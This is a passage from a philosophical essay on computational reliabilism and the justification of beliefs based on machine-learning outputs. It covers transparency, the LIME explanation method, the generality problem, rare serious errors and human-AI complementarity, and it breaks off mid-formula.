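Durán defines reliability indicators so broadly that every component of a learning ensemble would qualify as one. To that extent, the learning-ensemble account is a special case of computational reliabilism that lists indicators for one kind of algorithm.

In practice, the learning-ensemble account works better as a complement to computational reliabilism. The pneumonia model shows how much a more specific list can help. Someone with only Durán's three headings could have put the fault under any of them, whereas asking whether an output can serve its purpose leads almost directly to the fault. That question would also be worth asking about simulations and rule-based systems, so Durán could adopt it for algorithms in general. The learning-ensemble account could also borrow from Durán, since a learning ensemble would have been more useful in the microbiome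 case if it had included a record of outside criticism.

The accounts conflict only if they imply opposite conclusions about the same system. Suppose a new classifier has complete documentation and good results at five hospitals, but nobody outside the development team has examined it. By Ratti and Zuchowski's standard, people have reasons to believe that it is reliable, at least within its stated boundaries. Durán holds that technical performance and scientific knowledge may be insufficient even together, so on a strict reading nobody is yet justified in believing its outputs.

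Either side could remove this conflict with a small change. Ratti and Zuchowski present their components as examples, so they could add one for outside scrutiny. Durán could say that a lack of scrutiny lowers the confidence people should have in the classifier without ruling out justified belief. The second change seems better because it fits Durán's view that indicators come in degrees, and because every new system goes through a period when no outsider has examined it.

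## Whether justification can do without looking inside the algorithm

A hospital considering buying a new classifier that no outsider has examined may want to know how the classifier reaches its outputs. Under both accounts, people can have good grounds for relying on the outputs without knowing this. Defenders of transparency disagree, and their case is stronger than the version Durán attacks.

### The case for transparency

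Durán defines justification by transparency with two conditions that are necessary and jointly sufficient. Somebody must show, directly or indirectly, the path that led the algorithm to its output, and the person who believes the output must have reasons to think that this was the actual path. But someone who goes through an incorrect sum line by line can meet both conditions and learn only how the wrong answer came about, which few defenders of transparency would call a justification.

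In a footnote, Durán describes a more careful version, contextual transparency, citing the philosopher Carlos Zednik. It requires people to know also which regularities in the world the algorithm tracks. A radiologist would know this about a scan classifier if she knew that it responds to bright spots with ragged edges and that tumours often look like that. Durán concedes that this version is arguably more accurate about science, but he argues mainly against the simpler one.

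Contextual transparency can provide a reason for or against one particular output, which a success rate cannot. In a test of 1,000 scans, for example, the classifier raised 135 alarms, of which 40 were correct. The doctor of every flagged patient has the same figure to go on, about 30%. If one doctor could see that the classifier had reacted to a surgical clip, she could dismiss that alarm and still take the others seriously.

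The usual objection is that nobody can inspect so much computation. Durán, in *Against epistemic transparency in algorithmic science*, quotes Humphreys to that effect. In 2020, the philosopher Kathleen Creel distinguished three kinds of transparency, which makes this objection look less general than it sounds. The simulation of a cooling cup of coffee can illustrate them:

- Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, meaning the rules by which the whole system works. Someone who has it can notice that the simulation leaves out evaporation.
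- Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out the algorithm. It would reveal that the programmer typed 0.2 for the cooling rate instead of 0.1.
- Run transparency is knowledge of what happened when the program ran on a particular machine with particular data. It would reveal that one run started from 60 °C because somebody had loaded the wrong file.

Humphreys's argument is mostly about runs of a program, and people can still know a weather model's equations and read its code. Developers of a trained network can also read its code, and every weight, but they cannot state the rule the weights implement. Creel recommends seeking whichever kind of transparency a task requires and accepting partial transparency when full transparency isn't possible, and the speed of computers is not a reason to reject this advice.

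### How LIME explains an output

Many explanation tools are meant to supply part of the missing functional knowledge. Durán's example is LIME, which Marco Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016. It explains one output at a time by building a simple model that approximates the original model on inputs similar to that case.

Suppose a model has labelled a patient as having flu. LIME makes many altered copies of the patient's record, each with some of the symptoms changed, and runs the original model on all of them. It then looks through a class of readable models, such as short linear formulas or small decision trees, for the model g that minimises

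L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

Here f is the original model, and L measures how badly g imitates f on the altered records. The weighting π gives more weight to records close to the patient's own, and Ω penalizes complexity. The result is a list of contributions. In Durán's example, sneezing and headache count towards flu, and the absence of fatigue counts against it.

The imitation can be poor. Suppose the original model gives a 90% probability of flu to patients who both sneeze and have a headache, and 10% to everyone else. A linear formula fitted equally to all four combinations of these symptoms starts at −10% and adds 40 points for each symptom. It gives 70% for a patient with both symptoms and 30% for one who only sneezes, three times the model's figure. A doctor who read the formula would not learn that the model requires both symptoms together. LIME's weighting improves the fit for cases similar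 to the patient's but worsens it for less similar ones.

### The circularity argument

Durán has a more ambitious objection to transparency, which would apply even if LIME imitated every model perfectly. He argues that when Wu and Zhang defend their face classifier's outputs by pointing to its accuracy, they rely on the inner functions that account for that accuracy. But those functions also computed the outputs, so citing them in support of the outputs is circular.

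The first step is doubtful. Wu and Zhang obtained their accuracy figures by comparing outputs with labels that came from outside the network, and they could have done so without knowing any of its weights. Under Durán's own classification, this comparison is validation, an external indicator. If defending an output this way were circular, computational reliabilism would have to give up validation too.

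Justifying an answer by the steps that produced it is also not always circular. A pupil can multiply 17 by 24 by adding 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68 to get 408. These steps both produce the answer and justify it, because anyone can check each one without already believing that the answer is 408. The justification would be circular if the only reason to trust a step were that it led to 408. This is often the case with a single weight in a network, because the only reason to think its value is right is that the network performs well with it. The circularity argument therefore works against someone who merely lists weights or active units, but not against someone who can show that a network responds to a feature that medicine independently connects with disease.

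The second condition of the definition, that people need reasons to think they have been shown the actual path, better supports Durán's conclusion. LIME is itself an algorithm, and its explanation is another output. A doctor who relies on it needs reasons to think that LIME imitates this kind of model well, and these will include tests of LIME and the judgment of people who understand it, which are both reliability indicators. So transparency tools can't replace something like computational reliabilism, but they can add to it by helping to check the model.

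### What experts can learn from explanations

Durán notes, also in a footnote, the reply that an explanation tool might reveal high-level features that connect with knowledge of the field. This would give people reasons for or against believing the output. Durán put the reply more strongly in the 2023 manuscript, writing that such a tool could help evaluate whether the algorithm is scientifically sound. Neither version rebuts the reply, so the circularity argument seems to apply only to transparency that shows nothing beyond the algorithm's inner workings.

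Ribeiro and colleagues tested this use of explanations. They deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They then showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Ten of the students trusted the classifier before seeing LIME's explanations, which highlighted the snow, and three did afterwards. The number who mentioned snow as a possible feature rose from 12 to 25.

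That is good evidence that explanations can expose a fault, but weaker evidence for using them to support an output, because the students only had to recognise something plainly irrelevant. A highlighted tumour is harder to interpret. The highlighting shows a radiologist where the network responded but not which feature it responded to, and the network may have responded to the region's brightness when the shape was what mattered.

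Some researchers would use explanations only to question models, at least in part of their work. Biecek and Samek (2024), in *Explain to Question not to Justify*, separate explanations that serve human needs and values from those that help people examine and validate models, and they think researchers have neglected the second group. Peters (2024), by contrast, argues in *Living with Uncertainty* that explainable AI can provide public reasons that justify an opaque system's outputs, and doesn't think trust in AI-based science requires full transparency.

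The two positions are more similar than they appear. If an expert checks a network for the ten most likely shortcuts and finds none, that gives her some reason to believe its outputs. As with any other test, the strength of that reason depends on whether the check would have found a fault if there had been one.

### How warrant gets from indicators to outputs

Even if computational reliabilism can do without transparency, it still has to explain why its indicators justify anything. Alvarado (2024) raises three difficulties in *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*. Durán's chapter refers readers to this critique but does not answer it point by point, so some of the replies below come from elsewhere in the chapter and others are not Durán's.

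The first challenge concerns warrant transmission and "reliability-crediting properties". Warrant is the support that makes a belief justified, and the indicators bear only indirectly on the belief they are meant to support. BenevolentAI's search method has a good record in other programs, but the researchers' belief is about baricitinib. For the record to support that belief, the programmers must have implemented the method correctly, the new task must resemble the old ones, and the data must be sound. If each condition independently has a 90% chance of holding, the chance that all three do is only about 73%. It is also unclear what a validation test, a chemist's training and a public debate have in common that makes each of them a reason to credit an algorithm with reliability.

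Durán replies with a comparison to a microscope, which people trust because of its optics, its user's skill and the standards of a scientific community. The comparison makes it plausible that such different factors can work together, but it doesn't explain how they support trust in a particular image. In the preprint of the chapter, Durán wrote that indicators have a property that confers reliability, a claim that the published version leaves open.

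A better answer, though not Durán's, uses probability. Suppose half of all new scan classifiers are reliable, and that 90% of reliable classifiers and 20% of unreliable ones pass a test at an outside hospital. Out of 100 classifiers, 45 reliable and 10 unreliable ones pass, so a classifier that passes has an 82% chance of being reliable. If reliable classifiers classify 95% of scans correctly and unreliable ones about 60%, an output from a classifier that has passed has about an 89% chance of being correct, up from 77.5% before the test.

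On this approach, an indicator supports an output if reliable systems have it more often than unreliable ones do. Indicators need no other property in common. The drawback is that somebody has to know roughly how much more often reliable systems have each indicator. Researchers could measure this for tests at outside hospitals, but hardly anyone has tried to do so for expert debate or good documentation. Indicators also overlap. If the same three experts designed a system, validated it and then defended it in a debate, their approval at each stage should not count as independent evidence.

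### Features inside the artefact

Alvarado's second challenge is that an artefact's endogenous features, those within it, are indispensable to its reliability. In one sense this is obviously true. A thermometer is accurate because of what is in the tube and how the scale is marked, and certifying it doesn't change its readings. A reliabilist can accept this and add that people may learn that the thermometer is accurate without knowing why.

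The challenge is harder to answer if it is about how people learn that something is reliable. Suppose a research station has two thermometers, one filled with mercury and the other with alcohol, and their records are equally good because they agree in every test between 0 °C and 40 °C. Mercury freezes at about −39 °C, so the mercury thermometer will be useless on a night of −50 °C. Someone who knows what is inside the thermometers can foresee this without a test, but someone who relies only on the records would have to think of testing them in extreme cold, and may have no reason to.

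Ratti and Zuchowski make a similar argument against their own claim that transparency is redundant. In their example, a hospital uses a COVID-19 classifier while the virus mutates. If the hospital doesn't know what the classifier relies on, it can't tell whether the mutation affects the classifier until performance falls. Vandenburgh goes further and makes reliance on the right features a condition for knowledge.

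Durán's list of indicators contains much of an answer, because it includes the choice of architecture, modularity and the treatment of clumsy patches, which are all features of the algorithm itself. Durán can therefore agree that inner features matter and still deny that anybody has to trace an output through them. Microscope users likewise depend on well-made lenses without following individual rays of light. But then "external to the algorithm" no longer describes the indicators accurately. The defensible claim is that people can justify an output without reconstructing how the algorithm computed it. Schmidt and Blatt, who cite Alvarado here, take a similar position. They think that Durán and Formanek's sources of reliability reduce the need for transparency without removing it, and that people assessing a system need some knowledge of its basic inner working.

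A reliabilist can also point out that people often discover which features a model relies on without looking inside it. DeGrave and colleagues needed only the outputs of COVID-19 detectors on altered images to find that the detectors relied on the background. LIME also needs only a model's outputs on altered inputs. Durán classes it as a method of transparency because it indirectly shows what led to an output, but its method is closer to that of a validation test. This narrows the dispute over the second challenge. People do need to know what a model relies on, at least when they want to use it in new conditions, but they can learn much of this by experimenting with its inputs.

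### Opacity about errors

The third challenge is error-related opacity. A hospital may know that a classifier is wrong about 4% of scans without knowing which ones or why. With an older instrument, people often know the source of an error and can correct for it. If a bathroom scale always shows a kilogram too much, every reading is wrong, but its owner can subtract the kilogram to get her true weight. People can't correct a network this way if it is usually right but fails for unknown reasons.

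Durán accepts that even reliable algorithms sometimes misrepresent things or compute incorrect results, and that computational reliabilism offers no absolute assurances. Peters similarly argues that some uncertainty is unavoidable in science, even when humans do all the work, because induction always carries a risk of being wrong. Both points are correct, and they answer someone who demands certainty, but not someone who wants to know where a system fails.

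Error analysis is a more useful reply, and computational reliabilism accommodates it, since Durán lists error treatment among the technical indicators. Suppose the classifier made 400 mistakes on 10,000 test scans, and the developers sort the scans by sharpness.

| | Scans | Mistakes | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred scans | 900 | 360 | 40% |
| Sharp scans | 9,100 | 40 | 0.4% |

A hospital can avoid most of the mistakes by repeating every blurred scan, without anyone looking inside the network. But sorting works only for properties that somebody has recorded. If mistakes depend on a combination of pixels that has no name, sorting will not find it, and the 40 remaining errors may be of this kind. Alvarado's third challenge therefore does not refute computational reliabilism, but it shows that an assessment of reliability should not stop at the overall success rate. Two systems with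 the same rate can differ greatly in how well people understand their failures, and that should affect how far people rely on them.

### What indicators do

Indicators might make an algorithm reliable, they might be evidence that it is reliable, or they might be things a person must identify before she is justified in believing its outputs. Durán's texts support all three readings.

In the 2023 manuscript, Durán holds that people have justification "when we have identified the appropriate reliability indicators". Goldman's theory has no such requirement. Computational reliabilism, on Durán's account there, does not start by assuming that machine learning is reliable, and a central task is to find out which indicators support attributing reliability to it. In the 2026 definition, by contrast, a person is justified if and only if a reliable algorithmic system generated the output. Durán then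 introduces indicators as standards that people must have followed in building and maintaining the system. Shortly after the definition, though, Durán again writes that we have justification "by identifying" methods, metrics and competencies. Ratti and Zuchowski's components give people reasons to believe that a system is reliable, so they function as evidence.

These differences affect who is justified. Ratti and Zuchowski do not define justified belief, so the last column below covers reasons for thinking a system reliable.

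| Case | Justified by the 2026 definition? | Justified by the 2023 wording? | Reasons to believe the system reliable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A doctor uses a reliable, well-built classifier and has read the validation reports | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Another doctor uses the same classifier and knows nothing about it | Yes | No | No |
| A scientist in 2021 believes the cancer microbiome models because of their near-perfect test results | No | Perhaps | Yes, though misleading ones |
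| A student's untested program happens to be reliable | Unclear | No | No |

The student's case is unclear because the 2026 definition can be read in two ways. The program fails the definition if following the indicators is a condition separate from reliability, but meets it if following them is only the normal way to achieve reliability. Durán's closing remarks favour a third reading, on which being reliable means that people built and used the algorithm with suitable indicators. This reading can't be right, because a carefully built system would then count as reliable even if it were nearly always wrong.

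Whether computational reliabilism is still externalist depends on which of these versions Durán means. The 2026 definition, taken literally, is externalist about the believer, because the second doctor is justified by a fact she knows nothing about. The 2023 wording requires something she can point to, as traditional internalists did. It is external only in Durán's other sense, that the reasons come from outside the algorithm's workings. The learning-ensemble account is in a similar position. It treats reliability as a disposition that a system has regardless of what anyone thinks, but its fourteen components are reasons, and a document can't give anyone a reason until someone has read it. If Ratti and Zuchowski turned their standard into a condition on justified belief, most internalists could accept it.

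Computational reliabilism would be clearer if it separated two questions. The first is whether a belief has a sound connection with the truth, which depends on the system, as Goldman thought. The second is whether a doctor is sensible to rely on the system, which depends on the evidence available to her. The scientist in 2021 was sensible, or nearly so, to rely on models that were unreliable. The second doctor is lucky. Indicators are evidence, so they bear directly on the second question. They bear on the first only insofar as following them leads people to build better systems.

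One worry is that requiring evidence would leave most doctors unjustified, because they are too busy to read validation reports. Schmidt and Blatt argue that for most users, people affected by a system and the wider public, the most important resource is certification backed by institutions and industry standards. A doctor then needs a reason to trust the certifying body, which in turn needs the detailed evidence. This passes the difficulty on to the certifiers, who are better placed to deal with it.

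### Which process has to be reliable

Any version that appeals to the system's actual reliability faces the generality problem, which Earl Conee and Richard Feldman pressed against reliabilism in 1998. Each instance of forming a belief belongs to many types of process. Someone who looks out of a window and believes that there is a maple tree nearby is seeing, seeing in good light, recognising a tree by its leaves, and so on. These types have different success rates, so reliabilists need a principled way of choosing the one whose reliability matters for justification. Conee and Feldman argued that no available proposal succeeds.

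The program is only one candidate for the process being assessed, although its definite limits appear to make that process easier to identify. Suppose a classifier reports no cancer on a 35-year-old patient's scan, which was made with a portable scanner at one hospital. Suppose also that everyone agrees to call a process reliable if it is right at least 85% of the time.

| Process type | Correct outputs | Reliable? |
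|---|---|---|
| Networks of this design, whatever data developers train them on | 80% on average | No |
| This trained model, at all ten hospitals in the test | 9,400 of 10,000 (94%) | Yes |
| This trained model, at this hospital | 810 of 1,000 (81%) | No |
| The same, with portable scanners only | 186 of 300 (62%) | No |
| The same, with patients under 40 only | 9 of 10 (90%) | Yes |
| This trained model, on this exact scan | 0% or 100% | Only if the output is correct |

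The output and the patient are the same in every row, yet the verdict changes three times before the last row. The last row is the worst candidate. A classifier that always gives the same output for the same scan is either always right about that scan or always wrong, so every true output would be justified and every false one unjustified. Being justified would then be no different from being right, and Goldman meant to keep the two distinct.

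Durán's definition favours the third row over the second, because it counts the people and practices around the model as part of the algorithmic system. It does not exclude the fourth or fifth row. If the process also includes the person who reads the output, as Schmidt and Blatt hold, the table needs further rows for experienced and inexperienced doctors.

Stating the boundaries of reliability, as developers do in a learning ensemble, helps with this. If the documents limit the classifier to fixed scanners, the output for this patient falls outside the boundaries and the 94% doesn't support it. Developers who state a boundary also commit to a figure that others can test. But developers choose the boundary, so a company could set it at "adult hospital patients" and keep advertising the 94%, which would be true of the ten hospitals together but badly misleading about this patient.

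Narrower boundaries can also be worse, because fewer cases fall within them. By Hoeffding's inequality, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points for the 1,000 scans at this hospital and about 8 points for the 300 from portable scanners. For the ten patients under 40 it is 43 points, so their 90% is almost uninformative. Philosophers of probability call this difficulty the reference class problem. Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class for which we can compile reliable statistics. Here that is the class of portable scans, so the hospital should not believe the output without further tests.

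Reichenbach's rule is sensible, but it does not fully answer Conee and Feldman, who wanted to know which type settles whether the belief is justified. Under the rule, that depends on what people happen to have recorded. If the hospital had never noted which scanner it used, the narrowest class with good statistics would have been the whole hospital, even though the classifier would have been just as bad with portable scanners. This is acceptable if the question is what the hospital's evidence gives it reason to believe, but awkward for a theory on which justification depends on the process, whatever anyone knows about it.

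The rule also leaves open which properties to record, and these are hard to choose without some knowledge of what the model relies on. A hospital could divide its patients by age, scanner, time of day or thousands of other properties, and learn nothing from most of the divisions. If LIME or an experiment with altered images shows that the classifier's scores depend heavily on sharpness, the hospital knows to compare sharp scans with blurred ones, and may then find that most of the blurred ones come from its portable scanners.

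## Rare grave errors and decisions that can harm people

A hospital can learn where its errors are common by comparing sharp scans with blurred ones. It learns little this way about an error that happens once in 100,000 outputs, even if that error does more harm than all the others together. Humphreys based an objection to reliabilism on such errors in a 2020 talk, which Durán quotes and answers in the 2025 defence of the view.

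### One wrong suspect

Humphreys held that an agent's success "needs to be balanced with the severity of the errors that agent makes". He used the term SIS-error ("statistically insignificant but serious") for a grave error that is too rare to noticeably affect the success rate. Durán illustrates this with a system that compares faces to identify the suspect in a crime. The system is nearly always right, but in one case it names an innocent person. Its success rate hardly changes, so someone who judges it by that rate has no reason to doubt it. On Humphreys's view, this one error can justify withdrawing the judgement that the system is reliable.

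Forensic experts can tolerate an occasional wrong match when other evidence, above all DNA, helps to decide who is guilty. A wrong match is more dangerous when there is no DNA and the match is the main evidence.

Suppose two face-matching systems each produce 100,000 outputs and make 100 errors. The first makes only minor errors, missing matches that an examiner then finds by hand in ten minutes. The second makes 99 errors of this kind and one that sends an innocent man to prison, which we might count as 10,000 times as bad as a minor error.

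| | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in 100,000 outputs | 100 | 100 |
| Share of outputs correct | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Total harm, measured in minor errors | 100 | 10,099 |

Both systems are equally reliable if reliability means giving true outputs most of the time. But hardly anyone would be indifferent between their records, so Humphreys is right that the success rate leaves out something important. It is less clear that what it leaves out is part of reliability.

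The records are also weaker evidence about the two systems than they look. If both had the same long-run rate of one catastrophe in 100,000 outputs, each would have about a 37% chance of causing none in a run of this length and about a 37% chance of causing exactly one. If reliability is a propensity, then, the second system may be no less reliable than the first.

"Serious" could mean either harmful or absurd. Humphreys said that serious errors can undermine the belief that an agent "truly knows what they are talking about", which suggests that he meant absurd ones. Durán lets the relevant community decide which errors count and denies that they need have any moral character. An error can be harmful without being absurd, however. If a system confuses two brothers, the wrong one may go to prison, although a careful human could have made the same mistake. Matching a suspect with a lamp post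 harms nobody, because everyone sees the error, but it is a much better reason to suspect that something is wrong with the system.

### Durán's four conditions

Durán starts from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's remark that when deep learning fails, people cannot tell whether the fault is in the program, the method or a changed environment. Durán connects these faults with reliability indicators. He argues that non-random SIS-errors arise when an indicator is inadequate, incorrect or missing, and he gives a separate condition for each case.

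| Origin of the error | Durán's example | Condition | What people should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random fault | A one-off miscalculation | Run the algorithm at least twice under similar conditions | Keep the judgement of reliability if the error does not recur |
| Inadequate indicator | A method for matching uncovered faces, applied to people in surgical masks | Rely on the indicator only where the circumstances it depends on still hold | Suspend the judgement until they return or someone adapts the method |
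| Incorrect indicator | Facial measurements as the basis for classifying people as criminals | Keep the indicator unless a better one is available that would undermine the belief | Adopt the better indicator and revise the belief |
| Missing indicator | NarxCare, which wrongly flagged a patient for drug misuse | Let scientific and social scrutiny take precedence over other indicators | Check critical outputs, and let the community confirm or overturn the judgement |

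The article's abstract presents these conditions as a way to prevent SIS-errors. In the body, Durán says they are meant to make people less likely to have to withdraw their judgement when such errors occur. This aim is much more modest, and people could achieve it even if the innocent man stayed in prison.

The condition for random faults does not work well for neural networks. A trained network normally gives the same output whenever it receives the same two photographs, so a wrong match will recur and the condition will class it as systematic, even if no other pair of faces would cause it. The condition can also lead people to excuse real defects. Durán lists race conditions among random faults; these are flaws in which the result depends on which of two simultaneous operations finishes first. If such a flaw spoils one run in 1,000, a second run will almost certainly be correct, and people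 will attribute the first result to bad luck. A reviewer also pointed out that people cannot always rerun an algorithm, as with the Ariane 5 rocket. Durán replies that the rocket is better treated as a case of an incorrect indicator.

The condition for inadequate indicators is the most convincing. When masks make a face-matching method unreliable, border guards should stop relying on it for masked travellers, but they can keep using it for everyone else. Durán compares this with eyesight, which we trust on a clear day but not in fog. However, the guards need to know that masks matter before the first wrong match. The condition also does not cover errors within the method's proper range, such as confusing two brothers with uncovered faces, which is the kind of case Humphreys had in mind.

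Durán's example of incorrect indicators is again Wu and Zhang's face classifier. A better indicator would exclude facial traits and use measures that fit social, psychological or economic theories of crime. No face classifier can do this, so the condition defeats the classifier's claim to reliability instead of protecting it. That verdict is right, but the classifier's errors were not statistically insignificant to begin with, since it misclassified about one photograph in ten.

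NarxCare scores patients' risk of misusing prescription drugs. It flagged a patient, Kathryn, because her pets' prescriptions were listed under her name. This error may have been rare among all patients, but the same fault could affect anyone who collects such drugs for an animal. Durán thinks doctors should have checked her medical history, but limits such checks to critical outputs because checking every output would defeat the purpose of using an algorithm. If the tool flags 1% of 100,000 patients, doctors have 1,000 cases to check, which is feasible. However, these checks will miss at-risk patients whom the tool did not flag.

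They also depend on doctors who listen. *Machine Learning-Induced Epistemic Injustice in Medicine and Healthcare* (Pozzi, 2024) describes how a doctor may by default give a risk score more credibility than the patient's account. Pozzi argues that this can wrong the patient whether or not the score is accurate. Kathryn could have briefly explained about her pets, but a doctor who trusted the score too much might have dismissed her explanation as an excuse.

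### Whether Durán accepts the premise

Durán agrees that SIS-errors pose a fundamental challenge, but says they challenge every epistemology of algorithms, not only reliabilism. This seems right, since even a rule that everyone can read may produce a rare disaster. Durán also seems largely to accept Humphreys's premise that reliability depends on the quality of outputs as well as their quantity. But he resists the conclusion that a single grave error is always enough reason to withdraw the judgement of reliability, because he suspects this requires more certainty than any epistemology can provide.

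His own example of a grave error that does not reduce reliability is the danger that baricitinib poses to patients with weak immune systems. But that danger is a side effect of the drug, not an error in BenevolentAI's output.

A more serious problem is that Durán agrees in principle, in a footnote, with a reviewer who observed that minor errors can also result from inadequate, incorrect or missing indicators. The diagnosis therefore applies to errors of every size and does not explain why grave ones matter more. In this account, an error's gravity seems at most to give people a reason to investigate.

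Suppose investigators find that the second face-matching system often confuses siblings. Police should stop relying on its matches whenever a suspect has a brother of similar age. If investigators trace the error to a faulty memory chip, they can replace the chip and keep using the system. If they find no cause, which is a real possibility given the opacity about errors that Alvarado describes, Durán's conditions do not settle whether they should keep using it.

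They could set a separate limit for grave errors, but a strict limit is hard to test. To show with 95% confidence that catastrophes occur in fewer than one in a million outputs, testers would need about three million independent outputs with no catastrophes, and few laboratories could check that many. For very rare errors, testers therefore have to rely largely on evidence about how a system could fail, rather than on counting errors. This is a better argument for Durán's wide range of indicators than the four conditions are.

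### Purpose and trade-offs

Ratti and Zuchowski do not discuss SIS-errors, but two parts of a learning ensemble are relevant to them. One is the purpose function, which is the system's intended real-world use. A face-matching system directly produces a similarity score for two photographs. A wrong match wastes some of the detectives' time if the system is meant to give them leads, but it can ruin someone's life if police make arrests based on a match alone. Developers who state the purpose therefore partly settle which errors are grave, a question that Humphreys leaves open and Durán leaves to the community.

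The other part is justifying trade-offs. Someone has to choose how high the score must be before the system reports a match. With a low cutoff, the system might wrongly match 50 in every 100,000 pairs of different people and miss 2% of true matches. With a high cutoff, it might wrongly match only one pair in 100,000 but miss 25% of true matches. The low cutoff may suit detectives looking for leads, while a court would want the high one. To justify either choice, developers have to say roughly how many missed matches are as bad as one wrong match, which brings severity into the assessment before anyone is harmed.

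Even so, the learning ensembles of the two systems in the comparison could look the same. None of the fourteen components requires developers to sort errors by their consequences, and a report of 99.9% accuracy would be true of both systems. A justified cutoff makes wrong matches rarer, but a police force would still have to decide what to do about those that remain.

### Moral justification

In *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*, Smart, James and colleagues (2020) accept reliabilism as an account of belief but deny that it can justify decisions with serious moral consequences. They think people who use opaque models are already reliabilists in practice, and defend this with an example from the philosopher Richard Feldman. A novice and an expert birdwatcher both correctly identify a pink-spotted flycatcher. The novice is guessing. The expert cannot say exactly how she recognised the bird, but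 her method is reliable, so only her belief is justified. A well-trained bird classifier is like the expert, so Smart and colleagues consider demands to explain such models misplaced when the only question is whether to believe the output.

Smart and colleagues argue that decisions about people need more than reliability. To be morally justified, a decision must be open to challenge and give way to relevant new information, and someone must be accountable for it. Their main example is COMPAS, software that estimates how likely a prisoner is to reoffend (more accurately, to be rearrested) and that influences decisions about release. A prisoner cannot offer extenuating circumstances to COMPAS. The score may also reflect the rearrest rate in a group of 10,000 prisoners without giving any reason to expect that a particular prisoner will be rearrested. They recommend surrounding such models with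 a "moral wrapper" of carefully designed human processes that would let people contest outputs and hold someone accountable.

The conclusion is right, but they blame opacity too much. A printed table might give a prisoner two points for each earlier conviction and one point for being under 25. Anyone can read the table, but the prisoner still can't get it to take into account that his last offence was a first-time driver's mistake. He needs a hearing before someone who can depart from the score. An account of justified belief also isn't defective just because it doesn't justify actions. No rival account does that either, and a defender of transparency would also need moral reasons for acting on a prediction.

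However, information about the model can help him at the hearing. Kathryn could not have challenged her score effectively without learning which records went into it, because they included her pets' prescriptions. A list of the model's weights would not have helped her.

### Trusting an estimate and deciding what to do

In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) apply computational reliabilism to medical AI. They hold that a justified belief in an output is necessary but not sufficient for acting on it. If a reliable system calculates doses of chemotherapy, doctors are justified in believing that a dose is right, but they still have to consider whether the patient should have chemotherapy at all.

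In their best example, an algorithm detects that a premature baby has an increased risk of late-onset sepsis, a dangerous infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both groups put safety first, and the algorithm's output supports either choice.

A simple calculation shows why. Let C be the harm of giving antibiotics to a baby who does not need them, and H the extra harm of treating a real infection late. On average, it is better to treat at once if the risk of infection is greater than

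C / (C + H)

Suppose the algorithm estimates a baby's risk at 20%. A doctor who considers late treatment ten times as bad as needless antibiotics should treat any baby whose risk is above 9%, so she treats this one. Her colleague considers it three times as bad, which puts the threshold at 25%, so he waits. Both accept the same estimate on the same evidence, and no improvement in the algorithm's reliability would settle their disagreement.

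Durán and Jongsma use the separation to answer two common worries about opaque systems. One is that doctors can't be responsible for outputs they don't understand. Durán and Jongsma reply that doctors are already responsible for how they use MRI scanners, though many couldn't explain how the scanners work. The other worry is that algorithms will impose values on patients, for instance by ranking treatments by how far they extend life when a patient would rather suffer less. Durán and Jongsma attribute this problem to a lack of choice, not to opacity. They suggest that systems should offer several suitable treatments, with information about risks and side effects, for doctors and patients to discuss. The reply about values is convincing. The comparison with scanners is looser, because a radiologist can often recognise a faulty MRI image, but a doctor can't tell that a risk score is wrong just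 by looking at it.

Durán and Jongsma argue that computational reliabilism does not require transparency, but later in the article they call transparency "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing that black-box algorithms are reliable. These claims conflict unless the second concerns some minimal kind of transparency, and they leave the relation between transparency and computational reliabilism for future work. Durán still holds in later work that computational reliabilism does not require transparency.

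In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) found some of these arguments compelling but still saw reasons for fear. They first discussed the gap between epistemic and normative justification. One weak point is the claim that justified belief is necessary for action. How much evidence people need before they act depends on what happens if they are wrong. Someone who hears a smoke alarm in an unfamiliar building doesn't know how reliable it is, but she should still leave, because leaving is a minor inconvenience and staying could kill her. Likewise, a doctor may order a harmless extra test after a warning from an unproven system.

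This suggests a simpler answer to Humphreys than Durán's four conditions. The two face-matching systems may be equally reliable, but people should demand much stronger evidence before acting on a match that could imprison someone than before asking an examiner to look again. How much harm an error could do then affects the decision but not the meaning of "reliable". The drawback is that a judge or doctor learns less than they might have hoped from hearing that a system is reliable.

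### People and AI together

The January 2026 paper *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, which Durán wrote with Andrea Ferrario and Alessandro Facchini, connects reliability more closely with action. It argues that a reliable process gives people defeasible reasons, which further information can outweigh, to treat its outputs as "admissible inputs to action and further deliberation". The paper also makes acceptable trade-offs between errors part of what it means for an output to be adequate in high-stakes settings. Reliability itself then covers part of Humphreys's concern, since a system that makes the wrong kind of error too often would no longer count as giving adequate outputs.

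The indicator it proposes, complementarity, requires the team's loss to be lower than that of either member alone. Loss measures how bad the errors are, and whether a team meets the requirement depends heavily on how people calculate it. Here are invented results for 1,000 diagnoses.

| | Errors | Grave errors among them | Loss if all errors count equally | Loss if a grave error counts as 50 minor ones |
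|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor alone | 100 | 1 | 100 | 149 |
| AI alone | 80 | 2 | 80 | 178 |
| Doctor with AI | 85 | 0 | 85 | 85 |

If all errors count equally, the AI does best alone and the hospital has no reason to involve the doctor. Once grave errors count for more, the doctor and AI together do clearly better than either alone. The paper allows for measures other than simple error rates but does not work through the effect of rare catastrophes.

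Human involvement does not reliably improve accuracy. The paper cites a meta-analysis of over 100 studies by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which people with AI support often did better than people alone, but teams on average did not outperform their better member, and did worse than that member on prediction tasks. This is a problem for Durán's reliance on human checks and for the moral wrapper, because a person who can overrule a model may do so when it is right. There may still be good reasons to involve a person, since the accused can question one, but doing so won't necessarily reduce errors.

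Checks also take time. The paper defines the net gain from teamwork as

net gain = Δ − λc

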